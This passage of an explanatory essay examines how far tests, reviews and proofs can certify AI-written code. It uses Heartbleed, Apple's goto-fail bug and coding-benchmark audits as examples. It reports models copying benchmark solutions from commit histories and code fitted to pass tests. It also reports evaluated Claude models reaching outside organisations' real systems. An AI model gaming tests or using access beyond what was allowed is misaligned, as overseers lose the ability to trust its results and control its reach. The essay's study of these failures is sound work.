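# How far verification can certify AI-generated code and research results

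## What does it mean to verify code or a research result?

To verify a piece of work is to check it against a statement of what it must do or show. Engineers verify programs and microchips, mathematicians verify proofs, and scientists verify one another's findings. For most of its history, verification depended on a second person reading the work and looking for mistakes. Programmers added tests, and from the late 1960s computer scientists worked out how to prove statements about programs the way mathematicians prove theorems. AI systems now write much of the code, and some of the research, that people rely on, often faster than people can read it. Understanding what a check establishes about this work requires a few distinctions that people overlook in everyday speech.

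### The basic terms

A smart thermostat, for example, runs a small program that reads the room temperature, compares it with the owner's setting, and switches the boiler on or off. A *specification* states precisely what the program must do, such as "switch the boiler on when the room is colder than the set temperature, and off when it is warmer". A *property* is a single statement that must be true of the program's behaviour in every case, such as "the program never switches the boiler on while the water in it is hotter than 90 degrees". Most specifications contain several properties.

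A *defect* is a flaw that makes the program do something other than what its makers required. Suppose the programmer stored the temperatures as text instead of numbers. Computers sort text character by character, so "9" comes after "20" because 9 comes after 2. The program therefore treats a room at nine degrees as warmer than the owner's setting of twenty. The heating works all autumn, then stays off on the first night the room drops below ten degrees.

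Recognising that failure requires knowing what the right output would have been. An *oracle* is anything used to decide whether an output is right, such as a table of expected answers, an older thermostat that works correctly, or a person who notices that the kitchen is cold.

Even a perfect check of the thermostat's code doesn't check the compiler that translates it into machine instructions, the chip that executes them, or the sensor that supplies the temperature. If the sensor sticks at 21 degrees, correct code will still let the house freeze. These components are part of the *trusted computing base*, which is everything a guarantee depends on but doesn't check. "Trusted" means that the guarantee fails if the component is wrong, not that the component is known to be reliable.

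The specification can be wrong too. Suppose it contains the line "when nobody is at home, switch the boiler off", and the program does exactly that. The family goes away for two weeks in January and the pipes burst. The program still passes verification because it meets its specification. Checking whether the specification is what people wanted is called *validation*, and this specification fails. Testing the program against that line could not have exposed the problem, because the mistake was in the line itself.

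The requirement that nothing bad should happen can also mean two different things. A *safety property* requires that the system cause no harm; for example, a boiler must not overheat, even if a part fails. (In the theory of programming, the term covers any requirement that a stated bad event never occurs, harmful or not.) A *security property* must hold even when someone is trying to break it; for example, nobody without the owner's password can change the boiler's setting. If a message of exactly 4,097 characters makes the program skip the password check, such a message might arrive by accident once in a century, but an attacker who knows about the flaw could send one at any time.

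Most of this vocabulary carries over to research. Suppose a scientist, or an AI agent, wants to know whether smart thermostats lower gas bills, and writes a script that compares a thousand homes. The claim and the planned analysis serve as the specification. If the script silently drops every home with a missing reading for January, that is a defect, and a serious one if the coldest homes are the ones with missing readings. Validation also has a counterpart, since gas bills are a poor measure of savings if families have switched to electric heaters. But research usually lacks an oracle, because if anyone already knew the true saving, there would be little reason to run the study. Other scientists have to check the answer indirectly, by rerunning the original code on the original data (*reproduction*) or by testing the claim again with new data or an independently built study (*replication*).

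Any checker, whether a test suite or a human reviewer, can make two kinds of error: it can pass bad work and it can reject good work. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 proposed changes to a program contain a defect. The checker catches 90 of those and passes 10. It also rejects 5% of the 900 sound changes, which makes 45 false alarms. So about 1.2% of the changes that pass are defective, and a third of the rejections are mistaken, which may lead a busy team to start ignoring them. A checker could easily avoid the first kind of error by rejecting everything, or the second by passing everything. The number of defects that get through also depends on how much work is checked. If the team submits three times as many changes of the same quality, an equally accurate checker passes 30 defects instead of 10.

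### Why no universal checker exists

An ideal verifier would take any program and any property and always decide correctly whether the program has that property. Henry Gordon Rice published a proof in 1953 that no such verifier can exist. His theorem concerns properties of what programs do, not of how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

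The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a perfect checker existed for the property that a program never switches the boiler on above 90 degrees. For any program Q, one could write a thermostat program that first runs Q to its end and then switches the boiler on, whatever the temperature. If Q runs for ever, the thermostat never reaches the switch, and the property holds. If Q stops, the thermostat will switch the boiler on even at 95 degrees, and the property fails. The checker's verdict on the thermostat would therefore show whether Q stops, and a checker that could do this for every Q would contradict Turing's result. Much the same construction works for every property that the theorem covers.

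Rice's theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real thermostat has a finite number of internal states, so in principle one could go through them all. In practice there are too many, since even a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove something about a particular program. If the thermostat's code begins with the instruction "if the water is hotter than 90 degrees, switch the boiler off and end here", the proof is short. Above 90 degrees, the program ends before it reaches any command to switch the boiler on, and at 90 or below, the property sets no restriction. Real programs need far longer proofs, and finding them can take ingenuity, but once someone has written a proof out in full, checking its steps is mechanical.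 Fully automatic checkers must sometimes either return "cannot tell" or make one of the two errors.

Software for writing and checking formal proofs has existed for decades. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, describes how proof assistants such as Rocq, Isabelle and Lean let an author write a formal specification and then prove that the code satisfies it in every case, including those nobody thought to test. Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, likens a unit test, which checks one small piece of a program, to an experiment, because a pass shows that the code is right only under the conditions tried, while a single failure shows that it is wrong. A proof covers all conditions, but only for the properties stated in the specification.

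### Why the question has become pressing

Until recently, most code had a human author who more or less understood it, and often a colleague read it before it went into use. At the companies that build AI, people no longer write most of the code. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (Fortune, 2024). In *Cloud Next '26*, Pichai (2026) put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and said that engineers approve this code. By October he was calling the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

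Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports still higher shares. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure counts lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remainder includes other machine-generated lines. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* summarises the company's later filing for a stock market listing. According to the filing, Claude's share of code contributions was above 90% in September 2026, and the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

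All of these numbers come from companies describing products they sell. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing never defines a "contribution", and that Anthropic concedes there that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. For the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the code its typical engineer merged per day, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The jump in that multiple from 8 to 45 within one quarter is probably due partly to a change in what the company counted. Still, it is hard to doubt that code output is rising, including outside the AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about one billion commits (saved changes) in all of 2025, and by mid-2026, according to Anthropic, it was recording 275 million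 a week.

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) reports that some developers at a gathering of AI engineers thought people should stop reading code. The usual argument is that programmers once distrusted high-level languages such as C, which gave them less control than assembly language, but came to accept them. The analogy has some force, since hardly anyone now reads what a compiler produces. But a compiler translates from a language with a defined meaning, so engineers can test whether the translation is correct, while a request in English has no such definition. Anyone who stops reading a language model's output without adding another check makes the model part of the trusted computing base.

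Some firms are moving that way without having argued for it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers adopted AI tools in different months, so the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after adoption and subtract the change over the same period among colleagues whose AI use stayed constant.

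The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI increased the rate by a factor of about 1.5; the raw doubling also includes the effects of firm-wide changes. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at roughly half. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. If the 89% figure also applies to early 2025, the number of pull requests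 that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

He and colleagues found evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The rate of reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written work. They claim no more than that, because such measures miss many defects and reveal little about how maintainable the code is. A revert also happens only if somebody notices the fault, and fewer people were looking. The same limitation applies to a figure from Google, where code submissions rose 30% and rollbacks fell by a third in the four weeks after engineers began to use the company's Argon system. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* notes that those numbers do not establish how much of the improvement AI caused, or whether it will last.

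The company in the study was also unusually keen on AI and did not cap spending on the tools, so other firms may look different. The picture is milder in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI repositories from 224 organisations, where AI use was traceable in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. About 80% of the other pull requests had a formal review by a human other than the author. The rate was typically lower for AI-assisted ones, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific accounts produce most of it.

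Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck in its work, and now has Claude read every proposed code change before it merges. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that Claude's review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a gain, because the company's engineers had missed these bugs, but Claude would still have missed about two thirds of them.

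Human or automated review covers whatever the reviewer attends to. A test suite checks the program's output on inputs that someone chose, while property-based testing checks a general property on many generated inputs. Fuzzing runs the program on huge numbers of generated or mutated inputs to see whether any cause a crash or other fault. A formal proof covers every input the specification covers, but only for code inside the *verification boundary*; code outside it is assumed to be correct. For research results, reproduction checks whether the original data and code yield the reported result, and replication checks whether the claim holds up in new data or an independently built study.

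## Can a single implementation error defeat a security or safety property?

A single defect that passes every check a program's makers run is enough to make many security and safety properties false, and sometimes enough to cause serious harm. But a property can be false without anyone being harmed. People who disagree about how much one bug matters are often answering different questions, one about whether the property holds and the other about whether its failure causes harm.

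### Why one counterexample is enough

One of the thermostat's security properties was that nobody without the owner's password can change the boiler's setting. This property covers every message anyone could ever send, so a single message that changes the setting without the password makes it false, however many others the thermostat has correctly refused. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tests AI-written code by attacking it. The results have the same limit as those of a unit test: one successful attack proves that the code has a *vulnerability*, a defect that an attacker may be able to use, but failed attacks do not prove that it has none.

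As with the message of 4,097 characters, an attacker chooses the input, so the odds of hitting a bad one by chance are a poor measure of the program's security. Suppose each message carries a 64-bit number, and a programmer has left in a debugging shortcut that skips the password check when that number has one particular value. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 18 billion billion. A machine that tried a billion random values every second for a year would have about a 0.17% chance of finding the right one. Someone who has read the code can see the value and needs to send only one message. Keeping the source code secret makes this harder, but a skilled attacker can often work out the value from the compiled program.

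If the only worry is accidents, the odds of triggering a defect matter again. That shortcut is then practically harmless, because nobody will ever trigger it by chance. But a service that handles a billion messages a day will hit a defect triggered by one message in a billion about once a day.

Large systems also have many places where a defect could be. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, each with a 0.1% chance of being defective, and any defective part breaks the whole. If defects occur independently, the chance that the system is broken is

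1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%, even though each part is 99.9% likely to be sound. To bring that down to 1%, the makers would have to cut the defect rate per part to about one in 100,000. The figure also depends on how the defects are spread. Suppose the parts come in groups of ten copied from the same template, so that either all ten are defective or none are. The average is still one defective part per system, but the chance of having any at all is only about 10%.

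For a lot of software written in C and C++, it is close to true that any defective part breaks the whole. The parts of a running program normally share the same memory, and those languages do little to stop one part from reading or overwriting another's data. A mistake in a minor feature can therefore expose the most important secret in the program.

### Heartbleed and "goto fail"

In 2014 this happened to OpenSSL, a free library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. The encryption protocol, TLS, has an optional "heartbeat" that lets one side check whether the other is still connected, by sending a short message for the other side to send back. According to IOActive (2014), a security firm, the message consists of a type, a two-byte length, the content to be returned (the payload), and some padding. OpenSSL handled it roughly like this:

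```
1  type   = first byte of the message
2  length = next two bytes              // supplied by the sender
3  reply  = allocate(1 + 2 + length + 16)
4  copy "length" bytes, starting at the payload, into reply
5  send reply
```

Suppose an attacker sends a payload of one byte but gives its length as 60,000. Line 3 sets aside enough memory for a reply of that size. Line 4 copies the one real byte and the next 59,999 bytes of the server's memory. Line 5 sends the result to the attacker. The stolen memory could include other people's passwords, or the private key the server uses to prove its identity. Each message could extract up to 64 KB, and the attacker could keep sending more.

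The flaw became known as Heartbleed. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* traces it to code that never compared the claimed length with the number of bytes that had arrived. The heartbeat standard, RFC 6520, was not at fault. A comment in ETSI's copy of the repaired code cites it as the reason for silently discarding bad messages. Ordinary use did not reveal the flaw because normal clients give the true length. *Attack of the week: OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) points out that only OpenSSL versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f had the flaw, and that many sites had installed these because security professionals were urging them to adopt newer versions of TLS.

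*Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014) repaired OpenSSL with a few lines of code, which it credits to Adam Langley and Bodo Moeller. OpenSSF's *Lab Exercise oob1*, which teaches developers to fix this bug, explains that the hard part is remembering to check the limits every time, because C programs constantly read and write blocks of memory and C does not check the limits by default.

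Six weeks earlier, Langley (2014), in *Apple's SSL/TLS bug*, had explained an even smaller mistake. When a phone connects to a bank over TLS, the bank sends its certificate, which anyone can copy, and in many cases a temporary key that it has signed with its private key. The signature is the only proof that the phone is talking to the bank and not to someone who has copied the certificate. Simplified, Apple's code for checking the signature looked like this:

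```
1  err = add_to_hash(server_random);   if (err != 0) goto fail;
2  err = add_to_hash(temporary_key);   if (err != 0) goto fail;
3                                      goto fail;
4  err = finish_hash();                if (err != 0) goto fail;
5  err = check_signature();            if (err != 0) goto fail;
6  fail: return err;                   // 0 means no error
```

Each numbered line carries out one step and jumps to the end if that step fails. Line 3 is a stray, unconditional copy of the jump, so the program always skips from there to line 6. Because line 2 has just succeeded, `err` is 0, and the function reports that the signature is valid without checking it. An attacker on the same network could send the bank's real certificate and sign the temporary key with the wrong private key, or not sign it at all.

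Several safeguards did not help. The newest version of TLS used a different function without the bug, but the attacker could choose an older version that the phone still accepted. Some apps "pin" certificates, accepting only those they already know, but the certificate in this attack was genuine. Langley found that two widely used compilers gave no warning about the unreachable lines, even with their usual warnings switched on. A test could have caught the bug, but someone would have had to build a TLS server that sends badly signed messages.

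*Goto Fail* (2014) asked whether somebody had inserted the extra line on purpose, though Langley believed it was an accident. A planted defect can look exactly like an accidental one, so reading the code may not show which it is.

### Single errors in AI development

A well-known case from AI research involves a minus sign. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained language models at OpenAI to write text that people liked. Human labellers compared samples, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as a score, r. The language model then learned to maximise

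R = r − β log(π / ρ),

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a piece of text, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty stops the model from drifting into gibberish that happens to score well.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because reversing the whole of R turns the penalty for abandoning normal language into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing fluently while it was trained towards the lowest possible score. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep while this happened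 and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

The same method worked well despite many smaller errors. For the cheerful-text task, labellers chose the best of four samples, and the researchers agreed with the paid labellers' choices only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although some disagreements were over samples that were almost equally good. People still preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time. Mistakes in individual labels can partly cancel out, whereas the reversed sign affected every score in the same direction.

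A more recent case involved the setup of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the company found that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner, and neither company knew until the review. The property "a model under test cannot reach the internet" was therefore false from the start, and no model had to defeat a barrier to get online. Spot checks would probably have missed the six runs, since a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

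### How often AI-written code contains such errors

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven models 500 programming tasks each in areas where mistakes tend to cause security problems. Their analysis tool flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 resulting programs. For 1,055 findings, a solver (software that searches for values satisfying a logical formula) also produced a specific number that would trigger the fault.

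In a typical finding, a program needs memory for n four-byte integers, so it requests n × 4 bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2^32. If n is 2^30 + 1, the multiplication gives 4, so the program reserves room for one integer and then tries to store more than a billion. Blain and Noiseux regard such a value of n as proof that the flaw is exploitable.

That claims too much, because the solver could use any 32-bit value for n, whether or not an attacker could get that value into the program. On a 64-bit computer, C normally does this multiplication in 64 bits, where n × 4 does not wrap around. Blain and Noiseux also tried seven of their findings in practice, and six worked: four memory faults, a cracked password and a database attack. But they chose those seven themselves, they founded the company that makes the analysis tool, and they left out the AI companies' most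 capable models.

In an earlier and smaller set of programs, six established security tools missed 88 of the 90 flaws for which the solver had found a trigger. Blain and Noiseux see this as a serious blind spot in the tools, but it may partly reflect different definitions of a flaw. Some of the tools report a flaw only if they can trace a path to it from data that an attacker controls, and the solver did not require such a path. The 55.8% is therefore better read as the share of programs with suspicious code than as the share that an attacker could break into.

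Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, because they ran real attacks against the finished programs. They took 150 known vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and asked six leading AI agents to rewrite it from a description that did not mention security. Each vulnerability gave three tasks, ranging from a single function to a large part of the project. Depending on the agent, the new code passed the ordinary tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, passed both the ordinary and the security tests on only 25.1%. On most tasks, each agent wrote code that worked but could still be attacked.

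In one task, the agent Kimi-K3 had to write a feature for importing uploaded YAML files. Its code passed all 14 ordinary tests but failed all four security tests. The agent had loaded the files in the standard way, which lets a file's author decide what kinds of objects the server creates. Two other agents used the library's safe loader, which changes only a few words of code, and passed every test.

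Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from about 25% to 46%. Reminders helped less with flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data a response may reveal, because careful coding cannot supply the missing policy.

These rates do not apply to ordinary code, because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose places where programmers had already made mistakes, and favoured the harder ones. Several of them work for Alibaba, whose model helped to write the tests and was one of the six agents, though it ranked in the middle. For code in everyday use, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI. It found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of the files, and Python had the highest rate of any language. The overall figure is much lower than the benchmark rates, but it excludes weaknesses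 the analysis could not detect, and attackers may not be able to exploit all the weaknesses it includes.

Agents also copy errors from surrounding code. Sun and colleagues took 20 gaps in real C and C++ projects and prepared two versions of each project, identical except that similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check in one and lacked it in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that resisted the known attack 91% of the time when the similar code had the check and 42% when it didn't. Across five models, the average difference was 35.4 percentage points. In a separate experiment with web applications, where the agents didn't need to use the neighbouring code, insecure neighbouring code lowered the success rate by only 3.4 points on average. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. One overlooked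 error can therefore lead to several, as in the groups of ten identical parts.

### When one error is not enough

A single error causes harm only if something triggers it, nothing else stops the damage, and the security or safety property is one that a single failure or faulty line can defeat. Critics of bug counts point out that many bugs do not meet these conditions.

Many defects are out of an attacker's reach. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, call a flaw in the code a hazard, which becomes a risk only if an attacker can reliably exploit it. A web server may contain a dangerous function, but other code or the network's configuration may keep outside data from reaching it. This is a good objection to figures such as the 55.8%. But reachability depends on the rest of the system, which can change even if the faulty line stays the same. Suppose a function is safe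 because the only code that calls it limits n to 100. If an AI agent later reuses that function for numbers that arrive over the internet, the old defect becomes a vulnerability.

Aitel and Geer also ask whether bugs are sparse or dense. Fixing one of six exploitable bugs in a program removes a sixth of them, but fixing one of 6,000 makes almost no difference, because an attacker needs only one of the remaining 5,999. Knowing that most defects are harmless helps less as the number of defects grows.

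Other defences can also stop a fault from causing harm. In the one practical test that failed for Blain and Noiseux, AI-written code would have let a specially made archive write files outside its own folder, but the Python runtime blocked it. If two barriers each stop 99% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But a barrier helps only if it addresses the fault in question. Certificate pinning, for example, did not protect against Apple's stray line of code. The barrier must also be in use. Anthropic says checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. The safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, but the company had left them off to measure what the models could do.

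Finally, some properties limit how often something may go wrong. A company might require that its chatbot give dangerous advice in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. One bad answer does not break that rule, and a slightly worse filter produces slightly more bad answers, which the company can count and correct. By contrast, an attacker who steals a private key can keep using it after the server is repaired, until the owner replaces the key and others stop accepting the old one. A single error can still break a frequency limit if it affects every case, as a reversed sign in the chatbot's training code could.

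## How much does a passed test suite show?

Most code is checked by testing, whoever wrote it. Testing suits properties that limit how often something may go wrong, because a tester can estimate a failure rate by counting failures. But that estimate depends on where the test inputs came from, whether the expected answers are right, and whether the code's author wrote it to pass those particular tests.

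### What a run of passes establishes

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same source. Each input has a 1 − p chance of passing, so the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely an unbroken run of passes becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. To find that limit, set

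(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a program passes all 3,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.1%. A program that fails more often than once in 1,000 uses would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

A service that handles a million requests a day could meet this limit and still fail 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million takes three million tests, which is why random testing alone cannot demonstrate the reliability that engineers want from an aircraft. The limit also gives no assurance about the worst input. For example, 3,000 random tests would almost certainly miss the debugging shortcut in the password check. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues,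 gives a less extreme case, in which a bug triggered by one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of getting past 1,000 random tests.

The 5% is the chance that a program which fails once in 1,000 uses will pass all 3,000 tests. It is easy to misread as the chance that a program which passed is worse than the limit. If an AI agent writes 1,000 programs with that failure rate, about 50 will pass, and all 50 will still fail once in 1,000 uses. The difference matters more for AI agents than for people, because an agent can easily write another version whenever the tests fail. If it makes up to 20 independent attempts of that quality, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

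The 3/n limit assumes that the test inputs resemble those in real use, that the oracle is right, and that nobody has fitted the code to the tests. The thermostat that stores temperatures as text shows how each assumption can fail. Three thousand readings from a mild October, all between 10 and 25 degrees, would pass because the defect appears only below 10. If the programmer had produced the table of expected answers by running the same faulty code, the January readings would also pass. If the programmer had instead written an exception for each January reading that failed, the code would pass but be no more reliable at untested temperatures.

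### Coverage and its limits

Programmers mostly test with inputs that they expect to cause trouble, such as an empty list or the date 29 February, rather than random ones. Ten well-chosen tests can find more defects than a thousand random ones, but the 3/n limit doesn't apply to them because they aren't a random sample of the inputs that occur in use. Teams often judge such a suite by its *coverage*, which in its simplest form is the share of the program's lines that the tests run.

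Low coverage is a reliable warning. A coverage report on Apple's faulty TLS code would have shown that the signature check never ran, no matter how many connections the testers had tried.

High coverage is much weaker evidence. A single ordinary heartbeat message runs all five lines of the simplified OpenSSL code and gets a correct reply, so one test would have given that code 100% coverage with Heartbleed still in it. The defect was a missing comparison, which a coverage tool can't detect because it only counts the existing lines that tests run.

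A line can also run correctly a million times and fail on a value that no test supplied. Amrollahi and colleagues mention the binary search in Java's standard library, which looked for an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range. It found the middle by adding the positions of the range's two ends and halving the sum. A handful of searches in a three-item list would run every line. But Java's ordinary integers wrap around to negative numbers above 2,147,483,647, so the sum came out wrong for lists of more than about a billion items. The mistake stayed in the library for nearly a decade.

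*Branch coverage*, a stricter measure, requires each decision in the code to go both ways at least once. But a program with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2^20 possible routes through it, more than a million, and two tests may be enough for full branch coverage, one with every answer yes and one with every answer no. Those two tests would miss a defect that appears only when the third answer is yes and the fourteenth is no. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks anything. A test that runs the whole program and ignores the output gets the same coverage as one that compares every digit. A team that tells an agent to raise coverage to 90% may therefore get a suite that reaches the target but would catch little more than crashes.

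### Tests that check too little

Researchers usually measure how well AI systems write code by giving them a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and running tests on the results. HumanEval, an early and widely used benchmark, has 164 small Python problems. HumanEval+ keeps the problems and adds many more tests for each, so the difference between a system's scores on the two benchmarks shows how many wrong programs passed the original tests.

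Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, report both scores for a system built on Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote ten programs for each problem. Of the 1,640 programs, 1,519 (92.6%) passed the original tests and 1,270 (77.4%) passed the extended ones. So about one in six of the programs that passed the original tests had a fault those tests missed. The model wrote its programs in Dafny, a language designed for formal proof, and software then translated them into Python. Some failures may therefore come from the translation, and the rates for code written directly in Python could differ. The drop is not unique to this system, since Amrollahi and colleagues report that roughly a third of previously passing solutions failed the extended tests.

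These are short, self-contained functions with clear instructions, which should be the easiest kind of code to test. Larger tasks have the same problem. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, a model tries to repair a codebase, and the project's tests check the repair. Amrollahi and colleagues describe UTBoost, a later project that used a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench. The new tests exposed 92 wrong repairs that the old ones had accepted, and showed that the leaderboard scores were 6 to 7 points too high.

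Amrollahi and colleagues see a pattern in this. Researchers publish a benchmark, models learn to pass it, and somebody finds a kind of bug that the tests miss. Others then add tests for it, and the process repeats. Amrollahi and colleagues conclude that no amount of added testing turns a pass into a general guarantee. Extra tests can still be worthwhile, since HumanEval+ caught 249 faulty programs that would otherwise have counted as correct.

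### Tests that are wrong

Longer test suites do not help if the expected answers are mistaken. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems selected from 1,699 that engineers had reviewed, three per problem, to remove those with unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, covering the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138.

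Most of these faults cause the tests to reject correct code. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that the problem description never mentions. One test file begins by importing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original repair happened to use. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests check features beyond those described. One description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a repair that fixed three, so a model that fixes only the described bug will fail.

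The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing. Even if the other 362 problems are all sound, the 82 flawed ones make up about 16% of the 500. That is more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

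Many tests in SWE-bench Pro are again too strict, and some task descriptions leave out what the tests require or point towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair can pass. The agents named this as the problem in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. The gap suggests that a test that accepts bad work is harder to notice than one that rejects good work, since only a wrong rejection leaves a failure for someone to investigate.

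The pass rates are a sign that something was wrong. In eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 tasks passed. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. (With the agents' count, it is at least 56.) The score counts all of these passes as successes, though in some the model probably guessed an unstated detail correctly, and in others it may have remembered the original repair or submitted an incomplete one that the tests didn't catch.

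### Code fitted to the tests

Models can memorize the repairs in SWE-bench because its projects are public and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash hints about SWE-bench Verified problems, in one case only a problem's identifying number. Each model reproduced the original repair or the wording of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not call for. The model's written reasoning shows it recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

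A repair the model remembers may be good code, since a person wrote it and the project accepted it. The pass is then misleading only about the model's ability, because a high score on remembered problems does not predict how the model will do on new ones. When the model has written code to satisfy the tests instead of doing the task, the pass is misleading about the code too.

Training can encourage a model to write incorrect code that passes its tests. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that a test suite passes every correct program and every incorrect one it fails to catch. Training that rewards passing rewards both kinds equally, so the model may learn to write the incorrect kind if it is easier to write. The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that the test inputs are random with respect to the program's faults. It no longer applies once the tests have shaped the code, and a program can then pass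 all 3,000 tests but fail on nearly every other input.

Models also sometimes look for the answer instead of working it out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects such behaviour by changing the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent can pass these tests only by disregarding the instructions, so every pass is evidence of cheating.

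The standard precaution is to keep some tests hidden from whoever writes the code, as SWE-bench does, but hidden tests become less informative with repeated use. If an agent submits its code, learns that it failed, revises it and submits again, each round reveals a little about the tests. After enough rounds, the agent has fitted its code to tests it has never read. The 3/n limit therefore holds only if the team draws fresh inputs after the last change to the code, and starts again if the code fails on any of them.

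### What maintainers reject

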